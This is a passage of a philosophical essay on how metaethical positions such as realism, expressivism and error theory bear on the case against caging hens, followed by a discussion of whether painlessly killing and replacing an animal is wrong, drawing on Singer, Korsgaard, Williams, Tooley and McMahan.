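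Lewis argued in 2005 that quasi-realism is a kind of fictionalism, the view that people speak as if something were so without believing it. Many readers thought he had misunderstood Blackburn, who doesn't think people are pretending when they say that cannibalism is wrong. Schwarz defends Lewis by arguing that Lewis had a different sort of sentence in mind, such as "there are properties that we can detect and that inevitably make us approve or disapprove of whatever has them". Blackburn wants to reject this piece of realist theory, yet it seems to follow from things he accepts. If he says it without believing it, he is engaging in make-believe, at least about theory.

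Blackburn answered that he wants to justify ordinary moral talk, not philosophers' theories about it. A commenter on Schwarz's essay suggested that the special logic of quasi-realism might allow ordinary moral arguments but block the step from moral talk to realist theory. Schwarz replied that the step looks valid, and that quasi-realists have worked hard to respect people's sense of which arguments are valid. Until someone works out the logic in enough detail, it's unclear whether Blackburn can justify moral talk without also justifying realist theory.

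Streumer argued in 2024 that a quasi-realist who reinterpreted and accepted every realist claim would become a realist, so nobody could believe quasi-realism even if it were true. Lillehammer and Möller (2025), in *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism*, reply that if quasi-realism is true, this person's words still express attitudes, whatever she now thinks they do, and she is merely mistaken about what she believes. Streumer has since argued that some realists can in turn borrow Blackburn's methods. Realists who identify wrongness with an ordinary property, such as being something the person judging disapproves of, can use these methods to say that kicking dogs would still be wrong if nobody thought so. He suggests that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant.

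Dreier (2020), in *The real and the quasi-real*, surveys several ways of drawing the line between realism and quasi-realism and declines to choose one as correct. One looks at the order of explanation. In Gibbard's version, which Schwenkenbecher and Rubin report, realists begin with moral facts and use them to explain what moral judgements are, whereas expressivists begin with the judgements and then explain talk of moral facts. A realist vet and a quasi-realist vet can therefore agree that a hen's pain is bad and would be bad even if nobody minded it. The realist thinks that in judging the pain bad she has recognised a fact about it, while the quasi-realist explains her own judgement by what she knows about the hen and how she responds to it.

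Blackburn thinks the realist's extra facts are unnecessary. In the dialogue, the quasi-realist compares them to a fifth wheel, since people who learn of the Nazi camps are horrified by what was done there and don't first need to consult a separate realm of moral properties. This is a fair objection to a realist who thinks of wrongness as something over and above the cruelty. It has less force against one who identifies the badness of pain with how the pain feels, because for her the pain and its badness are not two separate things to respond to. Blackburn also suggests that realists long for the authority that people once found in God, but even if some do, that doesn't show that realism is wrong.

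The difference is clearest with someone who knows all about the hen's pain and doesn't care. Many realists would say he has overlooked a reason that applies to him whatever he wants. A quasi-realist can use the same words, but she doesn't think his indifference comes from a failure of reasoning. Blackburn's expressivist says of a swindler who knows exactly what he is doing, "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head."

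## What each position does to the case against animal suffering

Philosophers who disagree about what makes the hen's pain bad often agree that people should not cause it. Korsgaard calls the way people now treat animals "a moral atrocity of enormous proportions". Nagel comments in The New York Review of Books that Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, would certainly agree. Yet Korsgaard is a Kantian who thinks all value depends on valuers, while Singer is a utilitarian who now believes in objective moral truths.

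A standard version of the case against caging hens runs as follows:

1. The caged hen suffers.
2. A creature's suffering gives other people a reason not to cause it.
3. Nothing about being a hen cancels that reason.
4. What people gain by keeping hens in cages is too small to outweigh it.
5. So keeping hens in cages is wrong.

The conclusion also relies on the assumption that it is wrong to act against a serious moral reason when nothing outweighs it. Few people who believe in such reasons would dispute that.

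### The hen's suffering and the human gain

Whether the hen suffers is a question about its mind, and theories of value don't help answer it. A realist and an error theorist who look at the same evidence about pain in birds should reach the same conclusion.

The size of the human gain is also largely a matter of fact. People can get eggs without cages, so the gain from caging hens is the savings it brings, not the pleasure of eating eggs. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, credits European Union regulations with ending the most extreme forms of confinement for hens, pigs and veal calves, and Europeans still eat eggs. Giving up meat would be a bigger sacrifice. But Singer told Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that he and his wife did not find it particularly difficult, and that the main nuisance was explaining themselves to friends.

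Nobody can measure a hen's pain precisely against a shopper's savings. Singer doesn't think this seriously weakens the case against animal suffering, and *Why Not Noah's Ark?* supports him, arguing that the case doesn't need a precise comparison. If the hen is in pain for much of its life and the cage saves the shopper a few coins on a box of eggs, a rough comparison is enough.

Metaethics can still affect how people make the comparison. Korsgaard denies that the goods of different creatures add up to a total, so she can't subtract the hens' pain from the shoppers' savings. According to Nagel, she follows Kant in holding that people may pursue their own ends only in ways that respect the standing of others as ends in themselves. For her, the question is whether someone could cage a hen to make eggs cheaper and still treat it as an end, and it is hard to see how.

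### Whether suffering gives everyone a reason

The theories differ most over the claim that a creature's suffering gives other people a reason not to cause it. Many realists accept the claim as it stands. Singer told Walker that everyone has a reason to reduce suffering, whether the sufferer is someone they love, a stranger or an animal. Philosophers call this an external reason, one that people have regardless of what they want.

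Realism alone doesn't guarantee that such a reason exists, so Singer also relies on Sidgwick's principle of impartiality. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), he explained that this principle rules out giving a being less weight because it belongs to another species, but allows giving more weight to beings that can experience greater goods. A hen's pain might therefore count for less than a human's if hens felt less, but not simply because it was a hen's.

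A subjectivist can agree that the hen's pain is bad, because the hen is against it. But the farmer has a reason to relieve it only if his own attitudes give him one. Bernard Williams held a view of this kind. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that, for Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. These motives include present desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction, and deliberation can involve imagination. A farmer who would care about the hen if he pictured life in the cage may therefore have a reason to open it, even if he doesn't want to now.

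If Korsgaard's argument from rational choice works, every rational person has such a reason. Otherwise, a constructivist may have to settle for Street's view that the farmer's reasons depend on his starting values.

Expressivists can also assert that the hen's suffering gives people a reason to act, but their theory doesn't settle whether they should assert it. Singer quotes Ayer's remark that all moral theories "are neutral as regards actual conduct". Ayer thought that analysing moral judgements was separate from making them. An expressivist who opposes cages must therefore rely on her own concern for hens.

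Error theorists reject the claim that animal suffering is bad, and with it the conclusion that caging hens is wrong. Singer, who is not an error theorist, distinguishes a strong sense of "mattering", which requires objective truths, from a weaker one in which things matter to people because they care about them. Someone can hate the torture of strangers without believing in objective values. An error theorist who hates suffering can still try to end it, and can point out to others who hate it that they are paying for it when they buy eggs from caged hens.

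| Position | Suffering gives others a reason | Being a hen doesn't cancel it | The human gain is too small | Caging hens is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Can support it as it stands | Can support it, whatever people's attitudes are | Supports it if the harm outweighs the benefit | True whatever anyone thinks, if the premises are true |
| Subjectivism | Reinterprets it: true for people whose attitudes oppose suffering | Reinterprets it: depends on whether those attitudes favour some species | Reinterprets it: compares what valuers care about | True by many people's standards, perhaps not by all |
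| Korsgaard's view | Supports it, if her argument from rational choice works | Supports it, because things can be good or bad for a hen | Reinterprets it: doesn't add up the goods of different creatures | Binds every rational person |
| Expressivism | Reinterprets it as voicing an attitude, and can then accept it | Treats it in the same way | Treats it in the same way | Anyone who opposes caging can assert it |
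| Error theory | Drops it | Leaves no reason to cancel | Leaves no reason to outweigh | Untrue, but so is the claim that caging is permissible |

### Minding about the dog but not the hen

Most people who hear this argument already care about some animals. A woman who can't bear to hear a dog with a broken leg whimper accepts that an animal's suffering can give people a reason to prevent it. If she buys eggs from caged hens without concern for the hens, she needs a difference that explains why only the dog's pain counts.

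Such a difference is hard to find. Dogs may be cleverer than hens, but she wouldn't think a stupid dog's broken leg mattered less. Her own dog is her companion, which is a good reason to pay its vet bills before a strange hen's, but she would also object if someone kicked a stray. She might say that people keep hens for their eggs, but that only describes the practice she is trying to justify.

Singer argues against speciesism, which *Science and Speciesism* says he defined in 1975 as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Most people think it wrong to give someone's interests extra weight just because of their race or sex, yet they give extra weight to human interests. They often defend this by pointing to rationality, self-awareness or autonomy. But they also rank humans who will never have these abilities above every animal, so Singer concludes that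 the abilities are not the real basis of their view.

He admits that people can escape an argument of this form by giving up one of the conflicting beliefs. In this case they could say that racism and sexism are not wrong, "unpalatable as it may be", just as the woman could stop minding about the dog.

Some people instead extend their concern from pets to farm animals. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that the animal welfare movement focused on cats and dogs when he first got involved. Some people who joined out of concern for those animals later realized that farm animals suffer in far greater numbers. This is weak evidence about people in general, since anyone who preferred to stop caring about dogs was unlikely to join the movement.

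Realists, subjectivists and expressivists can all argue from consistency. A realist can say that if there is no relevant difference between the animals, the woman's beliefs about them can't both be true. A subjectivist can say that her own values already give her a reason not to buy the eggs. An expressivist can criticise what Blackburn calls a fracture in her attitudes.

These philosophers may disagree about which way she should change. A realist who thinks suffering is bad can say it would be a mistake for her to stop caring about the dog. On Street's view, it would be a mistake only if it conflicted with other things she values. It probably would, because few people could stop caring about dogs and leave the rest of their values intact.

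### Someone who cares about no animal

Arguments from consistency don't work against someone who has no concern for animals to begin with. Suppose a man gives no weight to any animal's suffering, whether a dog's or a hen's. He knows that both suffer, but none of his other values commits him to caring. Unlike Gibbard's Caligula, he takes no pleasure in suffering.

A realist who thinks that suffering gives everyone a reason can call this man mistaken, even if saying so doesn't persuade him. An expressivist can condemn his attitude without accusing him of bad reasoning, as Blackburn does with the swindler. Korsgaard would say that he commits himself to the hen's value whenever he treats his own toothache as worth relieving. An error theorist can oppose what he does but can't truthfully call it wrong.

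A subjectivist's case against a man who is indifferent to animal suffering depends on whose attitudes count. If hers count, she can truly call his indifference bad, but that gives him no reason to share her attitudes. If his own attitudes determine his reasons, she may have to grant that he has no reason to change.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that, on Williams's view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to. Grau replies that this misrepresents Williams, because deliberation can lead people to care about things they are now indifferent to. This is a good reply for ordinary indifferent people, including many farmers, but not for the man imagined here. No deliberation from his existing motives would lead him to care, so Williams's view implies that he has no reason to.

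Parfit could not understand how Williams failed to see that there are external reasons. Singer told Walker that this troubled Parfit because when thoughtful and knowledgeable people disagree about the most basic questions, it casts doubt on moral truth. The same worry applies when the realist says that the indifferent man has overlooked a reason, since Williams knew the arguments as well as anyone and did not think there were any such reasons.

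Other people can still restrain the man. A law against cruelty gives him a self-interested reason to leave animals alone, even if he has no other.

### Singer's change of mind

A similar figure, the amoralist, led Singer to change his metaethics. Singer studied under Hare at Oxford and accepted his prescriptivism for many years. In the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Mapping morality* (2022), Singer explains that the theory makes moral reasoning depend on using moral language. An amoralist who stops using it seems to have no reason, apart from self-interest, not to punch someone in the face for nothing. Singer tried for years to avoid this conclusion within Hare's theory and failed. After reading a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*, he came to think that there are objective moral truths.

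Singer's change of mind is a rough test of how much practical conclusions depend on metaethics. He wrote *Animal Liberation* as a follower of Hare, though *Science and Speciesism* notes that the book already quoted Sidgwick's principle. He gave up Hare's theory some thirty years later. In 2019 he still thought writing the book was probably the most useful thing he had done, and he also defended its call to boycott meat in his conversation with Walker.

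Singer's account of what is good changed more. Hare's theory, in which people must put themselves in everyone's position and take account of everyone's preferences, had led him to think that the right act is the one that best satisfies those preferences. Once he believed that things could be good whether or not anyone preferred them, he came to favour the view that only states of consciousness, such as pleasure and pain, have value in themselves. This makes little difference in the hen's case, because the hen is in pain and also wants the pain to stop. The two views differ more over painless killing.

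The test is not very demanding, because Singer was already committed to helping animals and was looking for a theory on which people have reasons not to harm others. It is unsurprising that the theory he chose did not make him abandon his conclusions about caging animals. Someone with weaker convictions about animals might have changed their views more.

### If duties reach only as far as sympathy

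Nagel describes two ways to resist conclusions like Korsgaard's and Singer's. One is to deny that anything has absolute value. On this view, moral requirements can rest only on the interests, motives and feelings of the people they apply to. Those people may all benefit from rules that let them live together in peace, which would justify duties to one another. Hens can't take part in such an arrangement, but if people share sympathy for animals, their sympathy can support a duty to treat animals humanely. How much the duty requires depends on how strong the sympathy is and which animals it covers.

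Many people feel more sympathy for dogs than for hens, so a hen might get less protection than a dog even if the hen suffers just as much. Sympathy may also depend on convenience. Nagel suspects that when cultured meat becomes cheaper than meat from slaughtered animals and just as tasty, present practices will "suddenly become morally unimaginable". If he is right, people tolerate these practices now partly because the alternatives are more expensive or less tasty. Someone who believes in absolute value will say that the animals' suffering was just as bad before the price fell.

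Korsgaard answers this view with an example that Nagel reports. Suppose people met rational beings who felt no sympathy for humans and were so powerful that they had nothing to fear from them and nothing to gain from a truce. On this view, the beings could kill, enslave or experiment on people without doing anything wrong. Most people find this unacceptable, but Nagel thinks that those who deny absolute value may be willing to accept it.

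They could soften the result by adding that humans would hate what these beings did and would have every reason to resist. But they couldn't say that the beings had a duty to stop. Anyone who finds that impossible to believe has similar reason to think that people would owe something to hens even if nobody felt sorry for them, because humans have much the same power over hens. A Kantian might reply that the beings would wrong humans because humans are rational and hens are not. But that would mean giving up the view being defended, because it bases duties on what the victims are like rather than on what the powerful feel.

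### Loyalty to one's own species

Nagel's other ground for resistance is that, although humans are no more valuable than other animals, people may favour humans out of solidarity, much as parents favour their own children. Korsgaard considers whether this could justify putting humans first in emergencies, such as when rats are spreading plague. Nagel thinks that even if it does, this is "a far cry" from allowing people to routinely sacrifice animals for the pleasure of eating them.

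In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan offers a reason to agree. A parent has a much stronger reason to protect her own child than to protect a stranger, but that hardly weakens her reason not to kill the stranger. Special ties strengthen people's reasons to help those close to them without weakening their reasons not to harm others. Solidarity with humans therefore doesn't excuse keeping the hen in a cage, because that harms it. McMahan also thinks that belonging to the same species is a weak tie, more like belonging to the same race than like being someone's parent.

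Williams defended partiality towards humans in *The Human Prejudice*. As Grau explains, Williams thought that when racists and sexists try to justify themselves, they usually appeal to something else, such as a supposed difference in intelligence, which turns out to be a rationalisation. By contrast, people openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason, and it doesn't seem to need a further reason. If someone says that humans matter more because they have language and culture, we can ask why those abilities matter more than the amazing abilities of insects, and the answer is probably that they are ours. Williams thought that philosophers who care instead about sentience or rationality have no firmer basis for doing so.

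Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks nobody would much mind. Grau answers that people would still regard the silicon half as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being is not a biologist's classification. Grau's answer seems right, but loyalty to humanity, in either the ordinary or the biological sense, does not justify the woman who cares about dogs and not hens, since neither animal is human.

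Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us, or at least without our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He suspected that philosophers who reject the human prejudice would have to collaborate with the aliens. People who would resist are relying on loyalty to their species, which he compared to the loyalty of a people defending its culture against assimilation.

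Singer accepted the challenge in a 2009 reply that Grau quotes. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, people should reject the instinct to side with their tribe or species and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Savulescu suggested that people could resist out of self-interest, even against their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

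In Williams's example, humans are defending themselves against aliens who threaten to destroy or remake them, and many people would probably side with him. Hens threaten nobody, and the farmer resembles the aliens more than the hens do.

Williams also argued against the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought such an observer would find the experience unendurable and want to annihilate the planet, and that people must care unequally to stay sane. Singer replied that an impartial observer would also take account of pleasures and satisfactions. Grau doubts that these would be much consolation. He recalls Ivan Karamazov's question, in Dostoevsky's novel, whether anyone would agree to create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death. Grau may be right about what the observer would feel, but the case against cages only requires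 people to recognise that the hen's suffering counts, not to take on all the world's suffering.

Williams described his critics' outlook as an "attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of course notes, objects that people can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important, just as Williams judges from that point of view that they are. Singer's opposition to speciesism therefore need not involve any cosmic viewpoint, even though he now believes in objective moral truths.

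Williams thought that people already have reasons to extend their sympathies to other animals, so his view is not a defence of keeping them in cages. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the moral arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing". McMahan recalls that Williams was dismissive of vegetarians. For years McMahan assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat, but when he read the essay, he found nothing in it that could justify present practices.

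### Animal rights from a human standpoint

Campaigners often say that animals have rights or dignity, as well as that they suffer. Critics can accuse them of changing the subject, because rights and dignity seem different from welfare. Regan wanted them to be different, so he based respect for animals on inherent value, which would rule out using them or killing them painlessly as well as making them suffer. Someone who doubts that animals have inherent value may conclude that talk of their rights is empty.

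On an expressivist account, people who say that a circus violates a bear's dignity by dressing it in a tutu may be voicing concern for the bear's welfare, even if the bear isn't suffering at that moment. Similarly, a man who loves his mother may object when people mock her behind her back, even though she will never know, because he cares about her and not only about how she feels. On this account, people can speak of animal rights without supposing that animals have some further property besides their welfare.

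Expressivism explains why people who care about animals talk about rights, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to care. Expressivists can add that animals would have these rights even if nobody cared about them, but only if quasi-realism succeeds.

In *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, Zanghellini (2025) argues that animals have moral rights because their well-being matters independently of ours, but that people can affirm these rights only from a human standpoint. He starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a creature can have rights only if its well-being has ultimate value. Raz pointed out that someone could value a dog's well-being for its own sake, as part of a good human life, without thinking it had value apart from human lives. People can value art in the same way.

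Zanghellini thinks this middle position is unstable when applied to animals. Living with a dog is good for a person only if the person treats the dog well, and treating it well matters because of what it does for the dog. A painting has no interests, so this argument doesn't apply to art. He concludes that anyone who accepts that animals are more than useful things must also accept that their interests matter in their own right and can give people duties.

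He calls even this conclusion human-centred because people can understand animals and decide what to do about them only with human minds, and because they give human interests special importance, especially when vital interests conflict. In one example, a superior race of vampires can survive only by feeding on people. Humans wouldn't consider whether the vampires' finer minds entitled them to feed on people. They would defend themselves, even if they had to exterminate the vampires. Similarly, if starving rats threaten a community's last food, the community may put its own survival first without claiming to be superior to rats.

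People judge with human minds, but that doesn't make their judgments about humans, just as doing arithmetic with human minds doesn't make arithmetic about humans. The claim that human interests come first is more controversial. Zanghellini adopts Korsgaard's idea that everything good is good for someone, and infers that human good must rank higher for humans. But the same reasoning would rank each person's own good highest for that person, so it seems to support egoism as much as solidarity with other humans. He distinguishes species from tribes and nations because some conflicts between species are a permanent feature of nature. That explains why people have to choose, but not why they should always choose their own side, and he doubts that the preference for humans can have a justification at all.

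Even if people are entitled to put human survival first, cheaper eggs are not a vital interest. Zanghellini wants stronger animal welfare laws and objects only to giving animals fundamental legal rights. He worries, among other things, that courts would then treat conflicts between animals and people as if they were conflicts between people.

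## Painless killing and what is lost when a life ends

Suppose the farmer opens the cage, has a vet set the hen's bone and gives the hen a good life in an orchard. One night he kills it without waking it. The hen feels nothing and never knows that it is about to die, so the case against causing suffering no longer applies. If the killing is still bad, it must be because of what the hen's death takes away. That leaves open what is lost and whether it has value only because somebody values it.

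### Whether it is good simply to be alive

One answer is that being alive is good in itself, whatever else a life contains. Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that death is bad for the person who dies because of the goods it takes away. Some of these goods, such as perception, desire, activity and thought, are so general that they make up human life. In a passage added when he revised the essay for a 1979 collection, Nagel writes that if we set aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even when it contains somewhat more bad than good.

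Nagel does not think that merely being biologically alive has this value. He compares dying now with spending twenty years in a coma and then dying without waking up. Almost everyone would be indifferent between the two, so the extra twenty years seem to be worth nothing to the person. Nagel values experience, which the hen has and a rosebush presumably lacks. He also says that he is discussing only what a life is worth to the one who lives it, not its "objective value", so even if he is right, he has not shown that life has inherent value.

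We can't easily judge what would remain of experience without its good and bad elements. Many people would happily sleep through a dull ten-hour flight, which is odd if ten hours of plain experience are emphatically good. They might feel differently if those ten hours were their last, but natural selection could explain that attachment to life. Perception and thought may also be among the good contents of a life, and if they are, nothing remains once we set those contents aside.

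Nagel's argument that death is a loss does not depend on this extra value. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm people because they no longer exist to suffer from it. Nagel replies with the case of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. A custodian meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most people would still think something terrible has happened to him, because they compare his condition with the life he would otherwise have had. If a loss can be bad for someone who never minds it, then the hen's death isn't necessarily harmless just because the hen doesn't mind it.

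A subjectivist can accept the example because the man would have been horrified by the injury beforehand. But the hen probably never had any attitude to the rest of its life.

### The permanently unconscious patient

A patient who will never regain consciousness seems, by Nagel's test, to gain nothing from staying alive, but many people think it would be wrong to kill her. *The value of life in English law* describes an "inviolability principle", on which human life itself has intrinsic value, though doctors may withdraw treatment in certain cases. Singer and the British philosopher John Harris, by contrast, think the value of a life depends on the person living it. According to Holm, in *The Contested Value of Life*, Harris's view implies that killing someone who has permanently lost the capacity to value her life does her no injustice.

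In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a life's value to the person living it from its sacredness, which doesn't depend on its being good for anyone. He argued that an early foetus has no interests, so abortion can't be against them. People who object to early abortion may really believe that it destroys something sacred.

People can hold something sacred, in Dworkin's sense, without wanting as much of it as possible. He didn't wish there were more paintings by Tintoretto, but he would have been appalled if someone had destroyed one. He thought people revere human life similarly, because of what nature and human effort have invested in it. This explains how someone can object to killing the unconscious patient without thinking that her life does her any good. It gives less reason to object to killing the hen, since many people who treat animal species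 as sacred don't feel the same way about individual animals.

Dworkin's distinction doesn't settle where the value comes from. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, the philosopher David Velleman argues that even if values could not exist without potential valuers, it doesn't follow that they must benefit anyone. A subjectivist could therefore say that people's reverence makes the patient's life sacred, while a realist would say that the reverence is right because the life is sacred. Korsgaard's view that everything good is good for someone rules out the realist's version.

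Dworkin also divided a person's interests into experiential interests, which concern how her life feels, and critical interests, which concern whether it goes as she thinks it should. Hershenov (2016) objects that neither kind explains why a patient with advanced dementia has an interest in a cure. On his view, the critical interests she once had do not survive the destruction of her brain. If he is right that she still has an interest in a cure, a creature can have an interest in a future that it does not now want.

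### Replacing one hen with another

Unlike the unconscious patient, the hen would have enjoyed its future. Suppose it had four good years left, each with 10 units of well-being, though nobody could measure a hen's life so precisely. The farmer has room for only one hen, and if he kills this one, he will raise another that gets four equally good years.

For a utilitarian who adds up well-being, the killing removes 40 units and the second hen adds 40, so nothing is lost overall. This is the replaceability argument. In The New York Review of Books, Nagel explains that utilitarians value the survival of animals only because they are "vessels for the occurrence of good experiences". Adding value for experience itself would make no difference, because the second hen would have as much experience as the first. If the second hen were slightly happier, replacing the first would be an improvement.

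The argument also applies to human beings. Nagel says that, for utilitarians, killing people is wrong because they dread death and because others grieve for them, not because it ends their lives. A hermit killed in his sleep and missed by nobody seems as replaceable as the hen.

*Eating animals the nice way* (McMahan, 2008) examines "benign carnivorism", in which people raise animals in good conditions, kill them painlessly and replace them. Its defenders often say that this is better for the animals, which would otherwise never have existed. McMahan replies that a good life can be good for an animal but can't be better for it than never existing, because if it had never existed, there would have been no animal to be worse off. No creature has an interest in coming into existence. When a farmer decides whether to kill a hen and replace it, the hen has an interest in living, while its replacement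 doesn't exist yet and has no interests.

The farmer might argue that he is only taking back what he gave. McMahan points out that the same reasoning would allow parents to kill their children. He also imagines a society that allows some extra people to be born on condition that doctors painlessly kill them at fifty and use their organs. They would have good lives, and they would not otherwise have existed, but the practice would clearly be wrong. The example shows that giving someone a good life is not enough to justify ending it. It doesn't prove that killing the hen is wrong, since McMahan thinks that people have rights that animals lack.

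A utilitarian can answer that the second hen's happiness is a reason to create it, whether or not it has any interests yet. McMahan thinks most people give such reasons little or no weight. They don't believe that a couple ought to have a child just because the child would be happy. But they do believe that people should not create a child who would be utterly miserable, and McMahan knows of no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The utilitarian view is simpler because it counts both happiness and misery, but it treats existing creatures as replaceable.

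### Whether the hen wants to go on living

A different argument for allowing the killing is that the hen never wanted its four years. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, starts from the idea that rights protect what their holders are able to want:

1. A creature has a right to life only if it is capable of wanting to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
2. It can want this only if it has the concept of a self that lasts through time, and believes that it is such a self.
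3. So a creature without this concept and belief has no right to life.

Tooley thinks this explains why torturing a newborn kitten for an hour is much worse than killing it. The kitten can want a sensation to stop without any idea of itself, so it can have a right not to be tortured. But Tooley thinks adult cats, dogs and polar bears might also have a right to life, in which case the way people treat them may be indefensible.

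In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) discusses how to choose between patients when doctors can't save them all. He finds much plausibility in an argument that killing a person is wrong because it means "thwarting that person's desire to go on living". On this argument, a 17-year-old and a 70-year-old who both fervently want to live suffer the same injustice if someone cuts their lives short. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* quotes his remark that a life matters because it is "someone's life", and that being alive is not enough. Harris thinks people give value to their own lives by taking an interest in them.

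The hen wants things too, such as grain, but many such wants give it no reason to stay alive. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan explains Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which give their owner no such reason, and categorical desires, which do. Wanting to scratch an itch is conditional, because the person would be just as content if the itch went away. A novelist's desire to finish a book is categorical. If a hen's desires are all conditional or concern only the next few moments, killing it takes away almost nothing it values, and may take away nothing if it is asleep.

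### Sleepers and infants

A sleeping novelist isn't thinking about the book either, yet almost nobody thinks it is fine to kill people in their sleep. Tooley therefore adds that killing also violates a right if the victim would want to live were they not temporarily unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to want to die. Another reply is that people keep their desires while they sleep, just as they keep their beliefs. Both replies seem to explain why killing the novelist is wrong, but neither shows that it is wrong to kill a creature that has never been able to think about its future.

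McMahan observes that a human infant may want someone to hold it but can't want anything for tomorrow. If death is bad only because it thwarts categorical desires, an infant's death is hardly bad for the infant, and may be bad if it is awake but not if it is asleep. He finds this absurd. The view also seems to imply that death is no worse for an infant than for a dog.

Tooley accepts that infants have no right to life, and suspects that the usual horror at infanticide is a taboo. He argues that an infant's potential to become a self-conscious adult does not give it that right. He imagines a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat that can think and talk. He says it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten instead of injecting it. He also argues that there is no moral difference between declining to start a process and stopping it before it has had its effect, if the motives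 are the same and stopping it takes little effort. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had been injected but had not yet gained these abilities. He concludes that the infant's potential is no different from the injected kitten's.

This argument works only if withholding a future from a creature is no worse than taking away a future it would otherwise have had. Someone who agrees with Nagel that death is a loss can deny this, because the injected kitten now has a long and rich life ahead of it and the other kitten doesn't.

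*Beyond infanticide* argues that accounts like Tooley's also fail to prohibit acts much harder to accept than infanticide. An example might be a painless operation that prevented a baby from ever becoming self-conscious. Tooley can't object that the grown child would mind, because the operation would leave it unable to mind.

Defenders of the desire-based view can count the desires a creature would have had later. McMahan thinks this creates a new problem, since never coming into existence prevents even more desires than dying does, and so would usually be worse. Defenders could restrict the account to creatures that already exist, but it would then be very close to the view that death is bad because it takes away a good future, whether or not the victim wants that future now.

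McMahan thinks we need this wider view even for adults. Some people agree to have a child only to please their partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything else. If such a person had died before having the child, death would have deprived them of a great good that they didn't want at the time. If an unwanted good can count as a loss, then we can't ignore the hen's next four years just because it has no desire for them.

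### Everything that can be good for the hen

Korsgaard thinks killing is bad for an animal even if the animal has no plans. According to The New York Review of Books, she holds that "life itself is a good for almost any animal" in reasonably good condition. She also denies that animals live only from moment to moment. They learn and remember, so earlier events change how they see later ones. Most mammals and birds therefore have lives that can be good or bad, not just a series of good or bad experiences. Such an animal's death is "the end of all value and goodness for her".

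The second hen's happiness can't compensate the first, since it isn't good for the first hen. According to a reviewer of her book, Korsgaard accepts that if two scenarios contain entirely different creatures, neither can be better than the other. The reviewer finds this implausible and imagines a world containing only one blobfish, which seems worse than ours. Korsgaard's view also implies that replacing the hen doesn't make things worse overall, because it allows no overall ranking of a future for the first hen against a future for the second. Her objection has to be that the farmer wrongs the first hen. She says that someone who eats an animal treats it as a mere means, so her case against killing depends on her disputed argument that animals are ends in themselves.

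Saying that a hen's life contains everything good for it also doesn't tell us how much the hen loses when it dies, because an old hen with one day left would lose everything too. Harris's view similarly treats the rest of a person's life as equally valuable however short it is. Holm objects that this makes lives equal without showing how much any of them is worth. If the farmer could save either the old hen or one with four good years left from a fire, but not both, most people would tell him to save the second, and neither theory easily explains why.

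Regan would reject the killing outright, because a creature with inherent value is not a container for experiences that someone may refill elsewhere.

### McMahan's time-relative interests

McMahan's own account gives the hen's future some weight, but less than a person's. A review of *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts two ways of measuring how bad a death is. One adds up all the good the victim would have had. The other, which McMahan prefers, measures the victim's "time-relative interest" in continuing to live, which depends on how good the future would be and how closely the victim's mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits strengthen that connection.

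In *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019), the philosopher Richard Chappell illustrates the idea of time-relative interests with the beginning of human life. Because an early embryo has no mind, it has no psychological connection to the adult it might become, so its death is not against its interests. A newborn has a slight connection to its adult self, so death harms it at least slightly. According to *The Scourges*, McMahan applies this account only to creatures that are not persons. He holds that killing a person is wrong because it fails to respect that person's worth, however good or bad the rest of their life would have been.

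Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hen's connection to itself is 50 per cent for the coming year, then 40, 30 and 20 per cent for the years after. Its interest in living is then 5 + 4 + 3 + 2, or 14 units, although its future contains 40 units of good. The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What the first hen loses | Does the second hen make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 40 | Yes, by having 40 units of its own |
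| Desire-based view | Nothing, or almost nothing | There is little or nothing to make up for |
| Korsgaard | 40, which is everything good for it | No, because nothing good for the second hen is good for the first |
| Regan | 40, though the wrong does not depend on the amount | No, because the first hen is not replaceable |
| McMahan | 14, after discounting | No, because the second hen had no interest in coming to exist |

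McMahan weighs an animal's interest against what people gain from eating it, which is only the extra pleasure of eating meat instead of a good meal made from plants. If four people share the hen and each gets half a unit of extra pleasure, their gain is 2 units against the hen's 14. He makes the same point with a larger animal that feeds twenty people, and thinks it "scarcely credible" that a few minutes of slightly greater pleasure could outweigh several years of an animal's life.

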